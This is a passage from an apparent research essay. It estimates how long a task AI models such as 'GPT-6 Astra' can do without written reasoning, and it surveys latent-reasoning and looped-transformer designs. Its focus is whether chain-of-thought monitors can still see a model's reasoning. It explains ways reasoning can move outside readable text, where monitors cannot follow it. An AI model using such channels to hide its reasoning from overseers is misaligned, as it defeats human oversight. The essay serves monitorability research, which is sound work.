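| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
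| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Hashing | 4% | 20% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

These scores were hard to turn into a horizon because Astra scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where its ability runs out. The fitted curve put the horizon at 2.5 hours but was almost flat, with a slope of about 0.28. It implies that Astra would get 42% of eight-hour tasks right in a single pass, which is hard to believe. The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks that Astra had nearly maxed out, they got 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to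 40 minutes.

In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, one reader objected that the result depends mainly on imaginary tasks scored as zero, and wouldn't be surprised if Astra managed 60% on tasks of two to four hours. This reader would conclude only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. The criticism seems fair, but the estimate for 80% reliability depends much less on the imaginary tasks, since it is about 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them. Whichever curve is right, Astra becomes unreliable on tasks that take a person more than a few minutes.

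*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a smaller experiment that shows roughly where Astra fails. Most of its 24 prompts are questions in which each fact leads to the next. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra always got this right, and Sol did 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade only as the last capital city down the Danube, and to 20% when it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol never got either of these versions right.

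The essay puts Astra's limit at four or five such hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. A person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra missed. So Astra's 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't mean it can do everything a person can do in 30 minutes, or even in two. A long problem may take a person half an hour because it requires a lot of recall or checking of cases, which a model can do in parallel, while a short riddle may consist entirely of steps that each depend on the one before.

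The essay's author at first suspected that Astra had memorised the test problems, but stopped thinking this likely after Astra did well on newly invented questions. The cause of the jump is less clear. Astra runs some of its layers more than once per token, but it also differs from its predecessors in other ways. The author also suspects that it is difficult to stop Claude from reasoning before it answers, which could make comparable figures for Anthropic's models hard to get.

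### From minutes to days

AI research consists largely of tasks that take people hours or days. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time until a model can do a task of length T without writing is

time = doubling time × log₂(T / h)

With h at 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an eight-hour task is 160 times as long as h, so h would have to double 7.3 times to reach it. That would take 7.3 years at one doubling a year. A 40-hour task is 800 times as long as h, or 9.6 doublings away. For Astra, with h at 30 minutes, the two tasks are 4 and 6.3 doublings away.

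The table also includes a faster rate, from models that can write their reasoning down. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. No one has shown that unwritten reasoning improves this fast, but the rate is useful as a high-end scenario.

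| Starting point | Doubling time | 8-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: 3 minutes, April 2026 | 12 months | 2033 | 2035 |
| Astra, low estimate: 8 minutes, September 2026 | 12 months | 2032 | 2034 |
| Astra, central estimate: 30 minutes, September 2026 | 12 months | 2030 | 2033 |
| Astra, central estimate: 30 minutes, September 2026 | 4.7 months | 2028 | 2029 |

If AI systems sharply speed up research before about 2028, they will probably still need to write down much of their reasoning, unless a new architecture gives them another way to carry it forward. If such systems arrive in the 2030s, the trend gives much less reason to expect this.

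If the length of tasks models can do with writing doubles every 4.7 months, and the length they can do without it doubles every 12, the ratio between the two doubles about every 8 months. Models would then depend more and more on text, even as they got better at working without it. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different tasks and different levels of reliability. Newer models have also exceeded the cyber projections, and AISI considers it unclear whether that marks a new, faster trend.

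Any of these dates could be badly wrong. The yearly doubling had held over seven years of data. Then, in a few months, Astra reached roughly the level forecast for the end of the decade. Another jump of the same size would take a 30-minute horizon past four hours. Extrapolating from GPT-5.5 and Astra alone would be even less reliable, because the jump between them may reflect a single change in design and not a lasting rate of growth.

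Progress could also slow down. If the estimate about layers is right, four more doublings of task length would require 1.3⁴, or 2.9, times the depth, and going from 3-minute tasks to 40-hour tasks would require about 12 times. Developers might not want to pay for that, though loops offer a cheaper way to add depth. The easiest gains may also come from the parts of long tasks that can be done in parallel. Once a model can do those, the steps that must be done in sequence could hold it back for much longer than a smooth curve suggests. Astra's modest scores on hashing, Sudoku and KenKen look like an early sign of this.

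Even a horizon of 40 hours wouldn't let a model do a week of research in one pass, because what a researcher does next depends on the results of earlier experiments. The model has to write the code, wait for the output and read it, so there will always be some text between passes. But that text could be little more than commands and results, if the model works out its reasons for choosing each experiment inside a single pass.

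## How could a model reason without words?

In a standard transformer, only the sampled token carries results from the top layer into the next forward pass. Researchers have tried to replace these tokens with the top layer's numbers, with blends of tokens or with invented symbols, and to send hidden numbers along with ordinary words. (Looped transformers add depth within a step instead.)

### Feeding the hidden state back

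The best-known design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built it at Meta from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, where it stops choosing tokens. Instead, it takes its last hidden state at position i, which is the residual stream after the top layer L, and uses it directly as the input at position i+1, written h(i, L) → h(i+1, 0). After a fixed number of latent steps, a closing marker switches the model back to writing.

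A pretrained model has never had hidden states as input, and there are no human examples of latent steps for it to imitate. Hao and colleagues therefore started with questions that had written solutions and removed the writing in stages. They replaced the first written step with one or two latent steps, then did the same for the first two written steps, and so on until only the answer was left. Training scored the model only on the remaining text, so a latent step could hold anything that helped predict that text and didn't have to restate the sentence it replaced.

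The stages were essential. Without them, the model scored 14.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, slightly below the 16.5% it scored with no reasoning steps. The training is slow because the model must compute latent steps one after another, while ordinary training handles every position in a text at once.

The table compares Coconut with written reasoning. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories, with statements like "every dax is a wug", and ProsQA has more dead ends. The numbers in brackets are the average number of tokens or latent steps per question.

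| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | Blank tokens, same staged training | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 98.8% (92.5) | 99.8% (9.0) | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| ProsQA | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) | 96.6% | 76.7% |
| GSM8K | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) | 24.1% | 16.5% |

Coconut did as well as written reasoning or better on the logic tests, with far fewer tokens. But the blank tokens did just as well, and they carry no information from one step to the next. So the gain there probably came from the staged training, and the hidden states added little. The hidden states did help on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than blank tokens, but it still scored almost 9 points lower than written reasoning.

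Part of that gap may come from a flaw in the original method. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that Coconut's intended reasoning pattern collapsed when the trained model was used. A modified version raised GPT-2's score on a GSM8K variant from 34.1% to 41.1%, close to Hao and colleagues' figure for written reasoning.

More latent steps don't seem to help, though. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 31% and 34% as the number of latent steps rose from 6 to 21. So Coconut has not yet shown anything like o1's gains from longer reasoning.

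### Can one vector hold several branches?

A written step commits the model to one continuation. Hao and colleagues argued that a hidden state can keep several continuations open, which could let a model search many paths at once. To test this, they interrupted the latent reasoning and had the model continue in words. In one puzzle, after the first latent step, the model had four categories to consider and gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch, below "grimpus", so it had evidently not committed to lempus. Hao and colleagues likened this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches level by level.

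The idea has mathematical support. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zhu and others on checking whether one point in a network can be reached from another. A two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts needs only as many steps as the network's diameter, while following a single path can take quadratically more. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses a simplified version of such a model and finds that training can produce these mixed states even if each training example shows only one path.

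A transformer can search this way, but Coconut may not. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained Coconut versions of four pretrained models, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA, the test that Hao and colleagues had designed to require search. Removing the latent steps lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. They also compared the hidden states at each step with those of a model that writes its reasoning. In that model, the hidden states favoured the next category in the chain at first and the final answer at the end, while in Coconut they favoured the final answer from the start. Coconut had apparently worked out the answer while reading the question and then copied it from one latent step to the next.

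Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles did use their latent steps. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without, and its hidden states spread probability over several possible next steps. Making these models wider helped much more than making them deeper. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may differ because pretraining teaches them to settle on a single token in their last layers, which works against keeping several options open.

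In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) checked whether the training data explained Coconut's success. They trained models that could answer directly, in written steps or in latent steps, all from the same data. On both logic tests, Coconut's latent mode did exactly as well as answering directly. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses a similar control, which keeps Coconut's staged training but replaces the fed-back states with learned placeholders. Any study that finds signs of search in hidden states needs a control like this, because the same signs might appear in a model without feedback.

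### Reading the latent steps

Where latent steps do matter, people may be able to decode them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied Coconut and CODI, a related design, on arithmetic problems. CODI jointly trains a model to reason in words and in hidden states, and makes the hidden states of the two modes more similar at a key token. To decode a latent step, Dilgren and Wiegreffe multiplied it by the matrix that normally converts the top layer's output into token scores, then took the ten highest-scoring tokens.

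In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top-scoring tokens in successive latent steps included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum. An automatic search for such sequences found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model and method. Complete solutions were harder to find when the answer was wrong.

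With ten candidate tokens per step, some matches could be coincidences, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that needs no known solution. It proposes a calculation for each latent step, alters the question, and checks whether the decoded tokens change as the calculation predicts. The method confirmed a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor latent reasoning, but the conditions were favourable. The models had six latent steps, which they had learned as replacements for short written equations. If a model developed thousands of latent steps through reinforcement learning, its training would do much less to keep them close to words.

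### Blending tokens

Feeding a model's hidden states back in as input is harder with larger models. According to *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), models below about 7 billion parameters typically use the same table of numbers to embed tokens and to score them, which keeps hidden states and embeddings compatible. Larger models usually have two separate tables, so their hidden states don't match the embeddings they take as input. Retraining a model to accept hidden states often fails or damages its other abilities.

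Soft Thinking avoids the problem by staying close to the embeddings the model knows. Instead of sampling one token, it averages the embeddings e(k) of all tokens k, weighted by their probabilities p(k):

next input = Σ p(k) · e(k)

If the model assigns a 70% probability to "add" and 30% to "multiply", its next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.3 times that of "multiply". The method requires no training. It blends tokens only during the reasoning, and the model writes its answer normally. It ends the reasoning early once the model has been confident for several steps in a row, because a long run of unfamiliar inputs can make the model repeat itself.

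Zhang and colleagues tried this on three reasoning models with 32 or 70 billion parameters. The average accuracy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B on four mathematics and science tests rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and the model used 11.6% fewer tokens. The largest reduction in tokens in any of their tests was 22.4%.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, used Zhang and colleagues' software on three 32-billion-parameter models, including QwQ, and got the opposite result. Over eight benchmarks, QwQ averaged 80.1% with blended tokens and 82.4% with ordinary sampling. The other two models averaged 4 and 6 points lower with blends than with ordinary sampling. On the 2024 AIME exam, the two teams' scores for QwQ with blends were 83.3% and 76.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30, so the averages over eight benchmarks are more informative.

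Wu and colleagues then compared the models' predictions after a blend with their predictions after the blend's most likely token alone. The two were nearly identical, while the second most likely token alone led to quite different predictions. When the researchers forced a blend of 60% one token and 40% another, the early layers developed both continuations, and the later layers dropped the weaker one.

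Most blends were dominated by one token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats in QwQ's blends, about what a 95%/5% split between two tokens would give. A model that almost always follows the most likely token behaves much as it would under greedy decoding, which picks that token every time and tends to produce repetitive text. Wu and colleagues added random noise to the blend weights and got better results than with either plain blending or ordinary sampling. Blending may therefore improve on sampling, but it doesn't look like a search through many lines of thought at once.

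### Reinforcement learning on blends

Plain Soft Thinking has no randomness in its reasoning, so it follows the same path every time. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to RL, which needs different attempts to compare.

Butt and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, got around this by adding noise to the blended inputs. This let them train chains of hundreds of continuous tokens without written solutions to copy from. Earlier methods that trained on written reasoning took too much compute to handle more than a few. Their models had up to 8 billion parameters, according to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025). Their best results came from a model that trained with blends but wrote ordinary text tokens in use. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* likewise uses blends mainly to get more varied attempts in training, and its finished model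 also reasons in ordinary text tokens.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) claims that RL on noisy blends can surpass RL on ordinary tokens, but acknowledges that the reasoning may degrade or become repetitive when the model encounters unfamiliar blends. This is a serious weakness for long tasks, where the model has more chances to encounter such blends.

### Symbols without human meaning

A model can also reason in discrete tokens that don't mean anything to people. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) of IBM added 64 new symbols to the vocabulary of existing models. Before answering, the model writes up to 128 of these symbols instead of an explanation, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought.

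The new symbols start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn what to do with them. The training alternates between two exercises, three times over:

1. The model processes a question, a written solution, a string of symbols and the answer. The symbols can draw on the written solution through attention, but the answer can't, so anything it needs from the solution has to come through the symbols.
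2. The model generates symbols from the question alone, and trains on them together with the correct answer.

The model is then trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which another language model grades its answers. The table compares results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, when trained this way and when trained with RL to reason in words. The numbers in brackets are average tokens per question, including the answer.

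| Test | Written reasoning | Abstract symbols |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.6% (1,671) | 90.8% (144) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5% (1,382) | 50.5% (174) |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 25.6% (9,343) | 24.4% (3,438) |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |

The savings on MATH-500 are impressive, and the symbols carry information. Shuffling them lowered accuracy there by almost 8 points, to 82.8%, which is below the 85.8% of a version trained only on questions and answers.

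The AIME result is less impressive than it looks. The model can write at most 128 symbols, so more than 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text in the answer. The model may still have done most of its reasoning in words on this test, the hardest one. The written baseline is also weak. Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen's built-in thinking mode to keep the comparison controlled, and scores around 25% are far below the 77.9% that DeepSeek's much larger model reached on an AIME exam.

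Since people can't read the symbols, the whole string counts as one unreadable run. In a model with 400 heavy operations per pass, a string of 128 symbols takes 51,200 operations in a row. That is within Roger's limit of 100,000 but over the stricter limit of 10,000.

### Words with a hidden channel alongside

The designs so far take words away. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, at Microsoft and two universities, kept them and added a second channel. The model samples and writes a token as usual, but the next input also contains the top layer's hidden state. If h is that hidden state and e is the embedding of the sampled token, then

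next input = (W₁ · h) ⊙ σ(W₂ · e)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices that the model learns. The function σ turns each number in W₂ · e into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

Training is the difficult part, because each input now depends on the previous position's hidden state. Wang and colleagues approximate this dependence by running the model over the same text several times. They take the hidden states from one run, shift them one position to the right, combine them with the tokens and run the model again. Each run handles all positions in parallel. To save compute, they used one run for 75% of the training, two for 22% and three for the last 3%, which took 28% more compute than using one run throughout. Without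 the last 3%, the feedback became unstable when it continued for longer than in training.

The resulting model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, it scored 71.8% on GSM8K. An ordinary transformer scored 68.4% with the same number of tokens and 70.1% with a trillion. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model scored 47.6%, compared with 44.9% and 50.0% for the ordinary transformer. These scores include a second run over the prompt, but most of the gain on GSM8K remained without it. Before instruction training, the hidden channel often led to shorter written solutions too. That effect shrank once the model had trained on written examples from ordinary models.

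A full-bandwidth transformer produces as much readable text as any other model, but information no longer has to pass through that text. It can pass from hidden state to hidden state for as long as the model keeps writing. At 400 heavy operations per pass, the unreadable run would exceed Roger's limit after 250 tokens. A monitor would see a normal chain of thought and could not tell from it how much reasoning the model was doing outside the text.

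One of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that this model doesn't use the feedback channel for long private chains of reasoning. They rebuilt the attention cache from stored text, without the original hidden states. Three parallel runs over the text recovered the cache with an error of about 1%, and the model's most likely next token was the same at 99.9% of positions. In three runs, a hidden state can influence only the next couple of inputs through the channel, so three runs shouldn't have been enough if the model had been building long chains of reasoning there. The test covered only four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and the model had never trained with more than three runs. A developer who trained it for longer chains might get a different result.

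Tirosh and colleagues show that such a channel can carry useful computation across many steps. Their design, LIFT, feeds back the 1,024 likeliest next tokens with their probabilities, alongside the sampled token. During most of LIFT's training, an existing language model, the teacher, supplies these probabilities, so LIFT can process all positions in parallel. They tested two-layer models on tracking the order of five objects through a sequence of shuffles. An ordinary transformer did no better than guessing at 12 shuffles, even with eight times as much training. A LIFT model with a recurrent teacher scored 96% at 32 shuffles and 65% at 64, although it had never trained on more than 16. With an ordinary transformer as its teacher, LIFT solved 12 shuffles but failed beyond the lengths it had trained on.

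At 1 billion parameters, LIFT predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer with the same training compute, and also did slightly better on most other tests. That comparison counts the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it. Tirosh and colleagues also built their own version of the full-bandwidth transformer, at 135 million parameters, and it did worse than an ordinary transformer at equal compute on every measure except arithmetic. Their model was much smaller than Wang and colleagues' and its code was a reconstruction, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that the design doesn't always beat an ordinary transformer.

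### Drafting a whole passage at once

DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, is by far the largest model here that learned to pass hidden information between steps. As Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, it predicts 256 tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It starts with random tokens, keeps the predictions it is confident about, replaces the others with new random tokens, and repeats this for up to 48 rounds, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. The finished passage then becomes ordinary text, and the model starts on the next 256 tokens.

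The model passes a draft that people can read from each round to the next, along with a blend of token embeddings for each position, computed with the same formula as in Soft Thinking. If the blends are unreadable, all the rounds form one opaque computation. Engels and colleagues put its opaque serial depth at up to 608,016 steps for 48 rounds, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size. The figure drops to 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's, if the blends are readable.

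To find out which figure is right, they limited each blend to the eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. Under either limit, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. Tokens above the probability cutoff were mostly guesses at the final text, meaning that they matched the word that ended up in that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. The top-eight lists contained more tokens that made no sense, but often only because the model had already given its first choice a very high probability, which left the other seven arbitrary.

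This supports the lower figure, but we can know what each draft contains without knowing how the model got from one draft to the next. Any token can change in any round, and later words can influence earlier ones, so the model can, for instance, settle on an answer before it fills in the reasoning that leads up to it. Monitoring still worked about as well for DiffusionGemma as for Gemma 4, which is better than Redwood Research's worries about diffusion models would suggest. Engels and colleagues attribute this partly to the design, which pushes hidden information towards the embeddings of real tokens. They warn that a different architecture, or a lot of reinforcement learning on results alone, could make such a model much more opaque.

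### What has worked at scale

In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replications, designs that replace words with hidden states compared less favorably with written reasoning in the larger of two models. On arithmetic with GPT-2, Coconut scored 33% and CODI 42%, compared with 42% for written reasoning. With Meta's Llama 3.2, which has 1 billion parameters, Coconut scored 36% and CODI 56%, compared with 59% for written reasoning. An earlier study got 45% from Coconut on the same Llama model, so some of its shortfall may come from the replication. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained both designs on a model with 4 billion parameters, but even that is tiny by current standards.

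The 1-billion-parameter full-bandwidth transformer is the largest model that has fairly clearly outperformed written reasoning at equal compute. Its pretraining used about as much compute as training an ordinary model on 512 billion tokens, yet it scored higher on GSM8K and MATH-500 than an ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens. But it added a hidden channel to written reasoning rather than replacing it, so the result doesn't show that a model can reason without writing.

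Above that size the evidence is weaker. Abstract Chain-of-Thought roughly matched written reasoning at 8 billion parameters and took much less compute to run, but it needed extra training and was compared with a weak baseline on the hardest problems. Wu and colleagues tested Soft Thinking at 32 billion parameters and did not reproduce its gains, and they did not repeat the 70-billion-parameter experiment. DiffusionGemma shows that a developer can release a large model that passes hidden numbers between steps. But it performs just as well when most of that information is removed, so it doesn't seem to rely on those numbers for much reasoning.

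None of these experiments trained a model with hidden-state feedback using the kind of reinforcement learning (RL) that made written reasoning so powerful. DeepSeek's model learned to write thousands of tokens per problem this way, while Butt and colleagues' continuous chains ran to hundreds. Wang and colleagues propose ways to train a full-bandwidth transformer with RL but have not tried them. RL often requires recomputing how likely an updated model would be to produce an earlier attempt. An ordinary transformer can do this for all tokens in parallel, but a model with hidden feedback has to replay the attempt token by token unless it reuses the old hidden states or approximates them with a few parallel runs. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the approximation stopped improving after three runs, leaving a small error. The approximation would probably get worse if RL taught the model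 to keep longer chains of thought in its hidden states, the ability that would let it stop relying on text.

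## Has a leading model already moved some reasoning out of text?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably moved a limited amount of its reasoning out of text. The first public sign was The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published about two days before OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. It reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning the model runs some of its layers more than once before it writes each token. Researchers also call this a looped transformer. A looped model still writes its reasoning in words, but it can do more reasoning before each word.

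### The same layers, more than once

The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018. In a 2026 article on Astra and looping, Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters that came out in July 2026. Nanbeige4.2 has 22 layers and handles each token in three steps:

1. It replaces the token with its embedding and runs this through all 22 layers, like any other transformer.
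2. Instead of converting the result into token scores, it sends the whole list of numbers back to the first layer and runs it through the same 22 layers again.
3. It converts the result of the second run into scores, and the software samples the next token.

If F stands for the 22 layers taken together, e for the embedding and h for the residual stream after each run, then

h₁ = F(e), and h₂ = F(h₁)

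The model stores weights for 22 layers and runs each token through them twice, so each token goes through 44 layers. The first layer does different work in each run because its input is different. In the first run it gets little more than the token itself, and in the second it gets the output of the first run.

Some designs loop only part of the stack. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, has two layers at the bottom, two at the top, and four in between that it repeats. Before every loop, Huginn combines the previous loop's result with the output of the bottom layers, so the original input stays available in every loop. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, and could then run the finished model with 64. The model could also stop early on a token if two loops in a row gave nearly the same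 prediction.

Other designs learn how many loops each token needs. The Universal Transformer computes a halting probability after each loop and stops when the probabilities add up to more than a threshold. ByteDance's Ouro learned a similar stopping rule, but Raschka notes that its published code runs all four loops for every token.

### What passes from one token to the next

In the previous section's designs, such as Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer, the top layer's numbers at one token become part of the input at the next. Looping alone doesn't do this, because only the sampled token goes back to the bottom of the model after the last loop.

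The attention cache doesn't get around this as long as each loop keeps its own entries. Nanbeige4.2 stores separate keys and values for the first and second runs, so it works like an ordinary 44-layer transformer whose upper half has the same weights as its lower half. At a later token, the second run can read what the second run computed at earlier tokens, but the first run can't. Information in the cache therefore only moves upward, and a chain of unwritten steps still can't continue past the top layer.

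This difference grows with the length of the text. A model that runs through its 100 layers twice per token can do 200 layers' worth of unwritten steps in a row, however many tokens it writes. If it passed its hidden state from each token to the next instead of looping, it could do 100,000 layers' worth over a thousand tokens.

A developer's cache setup could undo this. If the two runs shared one cache that kept the second run's entries, the chain could grow with every token, though it would be no longer than before if the cache kept only the first run's. Nanbeige's developers tried a shared cache, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

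### Why most models loop only two to four times

Looping mainly saves memory for weights. Nanbeige4.2 stores half as many layer weights as a model with 44 different layers would, but the tables that embed and score tokens, about a quarter of its 3 billion parameters, stay the same size. The model does about as much computation per token as the 44-layer model, both in training and in use, and needs just as large a cache.

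A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to give something up for every loop, such as width, distinct layers or training text. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports that the developers of Loopie, a looped model from July 2026, describe a long-standing finding that, at equal compute, multiplying the parameters by some number improves a model more than multiplying the loops by the same number. Loopie loops twice and has 20 billion parameters, of which it uses about 2 billion for each token. The essay calls it the largest looped model in the research literature up to that point.

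| Model | Parameters | Loops | Layers run per token | Heavy operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2 | 3 billion | 2 | 44 | 176 |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 | 768 |
| Huginn, average in training | 3.5 billion | 32 | 132 | about 560 |
| Huginn, in use | 3.5 billion | 64 | 260 | about 1,100 |

The operation counts use Roger's figure of four per layer, plus one per loop for the matrix that combines Huginn's inputs. Huginn's 64 loops repeat only four layers, so the result is less than three times as deep as GPT-3.

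New layers probably beat loops because they give the model more room for knowledge. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which reusing layers barely changed how much the model memorised but helped with multi-step mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports a similar result from a German team, who trained a 12-layer model with about 200 million parameters. When each layer could repeat its work up to three times, the model scored 22% higher in mathematics but hardly any higher on everyday knowledge. It also scored 6.4% higher in mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer model with the same compute. So for some kinds of reasoning, loops can be a better use of compute than new layers, at least in a very small model.

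Returns also diminish quickly. A research summary that Anthropic's model Fable wrote for the Astra essay cites a 2025 result in which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth. On that pattern, going from two loops to four helps only as much as going from one to two, but takes twice as much extra computation. Training can also become unstable. The summary cites a 318-million-parameter model that got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a stabilised version trained with up to 12. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops because a third brought little improvement and slowed training. Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, levelled off after about eight loops, though it kept improving on arithmetic and programming for longer.

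Two loops do seem worthwhile. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka reviews, compared looped and ordinary models with about the same compute per token, number of parameters and cache size. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the extra compute, the researchers narrowed the residual stream, then restored the parameter count by adding experts, small networks of which the model uses only a few for each token. In experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well.

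*Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a recipe for training with more loops, but its largest model has 1.7 billion parameters. Nobody has published a test of dozens of loops in a model anywhere near Astra's size.

### How deep is Astra?

According to the Astra essay's account of the original report, OpenAI's method resembles Huginn's, but the company limits its use to keep the chain of thought readable. A few hours after the report appeared, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on social media that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

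This statement doesn't mention loops. Raschka points out that it would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, and considers looping in Astra highly likely but unconfirmed. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which implies that OpenAI does use it. The essay's guess is three or four loops, assuming Astra has somewhat fewer distinct layers than GPT-4.

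OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. If it has 120 layers, a quarter more than GPT-3, it performs 480 heavy operations per token, and a model twice as deep performs 960. That is under 1% of the 100,000 operations that Roger allows between readable tokens, and under a tenth of the stricter limit of 10,000. The guess about GPT-4 hardly affects this result, because GPT-4 would need more than 12,500 layers for a model twice as deep to exceed Roger's limit, and more than 1,250 for it to exceed the stricter one. If Pachocki's figure covers every unreadable path through the model, including any through the cache, Astra clearly has text bottlenecks.

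The change may still be large. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Depth normally grows slowly. In open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, and if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Redwood expects depth to grow by about 22% a year. At that rate, depth would double in three to four years and triple in five to six.

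Gould and colleagues estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing, which allows a rough check. AISI measured a horizon for Astra 8.6 times as long as for GPT-5.6 Sol. If depth were the only cause, Astra would have to be 2.3 times as deep as Sol, which falls inside Redwood's range. The match is suggestive, but the estimate is shaky even for ordinary layers, and looping through layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Better training data or more reinforcement learning could also account for much of the jump.

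### Could OpenAI turn up the depth later?

Pachocki's statement describes the models as OpenAI runs them now. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that it would also be true of a model whose depth is adjustable and currently set low. He asked whether OpenAI could get better results by running Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little more training. He also asked whether the design makes it natural to increase depth massively in the next model, and whether Astra's unwritten reasoning is well above the trend. AISI's horizon measurement has since shown fairly clearly that it is well above the trend.

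Research is mixed on whether a model still works when it runs more loops than it usually did in training. Huginn worked with 64 loops, though it had rarely run that many in training. Geiping and colleagues had prepared it for this by varying the loop count. The Astra essay cites another study in which performance became unpredictable beyond the trained number. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trained Astra with a fixed or a varying number of loops.

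Repeating an ordinary model's layers without retraining it doesn't seem to reliably improve its accuracy. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes how a small team tried this in October 2026 on two finished Qwen models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 125 billion. The team ran groups of middle layers two or three times, moving the residual stream only part of the way on each pass so that later layers still received input close to what they normally get. None of the dozens of settings tried on the smaller model or the 34 tried on the larger one raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by more than chance, and several lowered it. The method had earlier gained 2.6 percentage points on a model with 4 billion parameters, and at most 1.1 on one with 30 billion.

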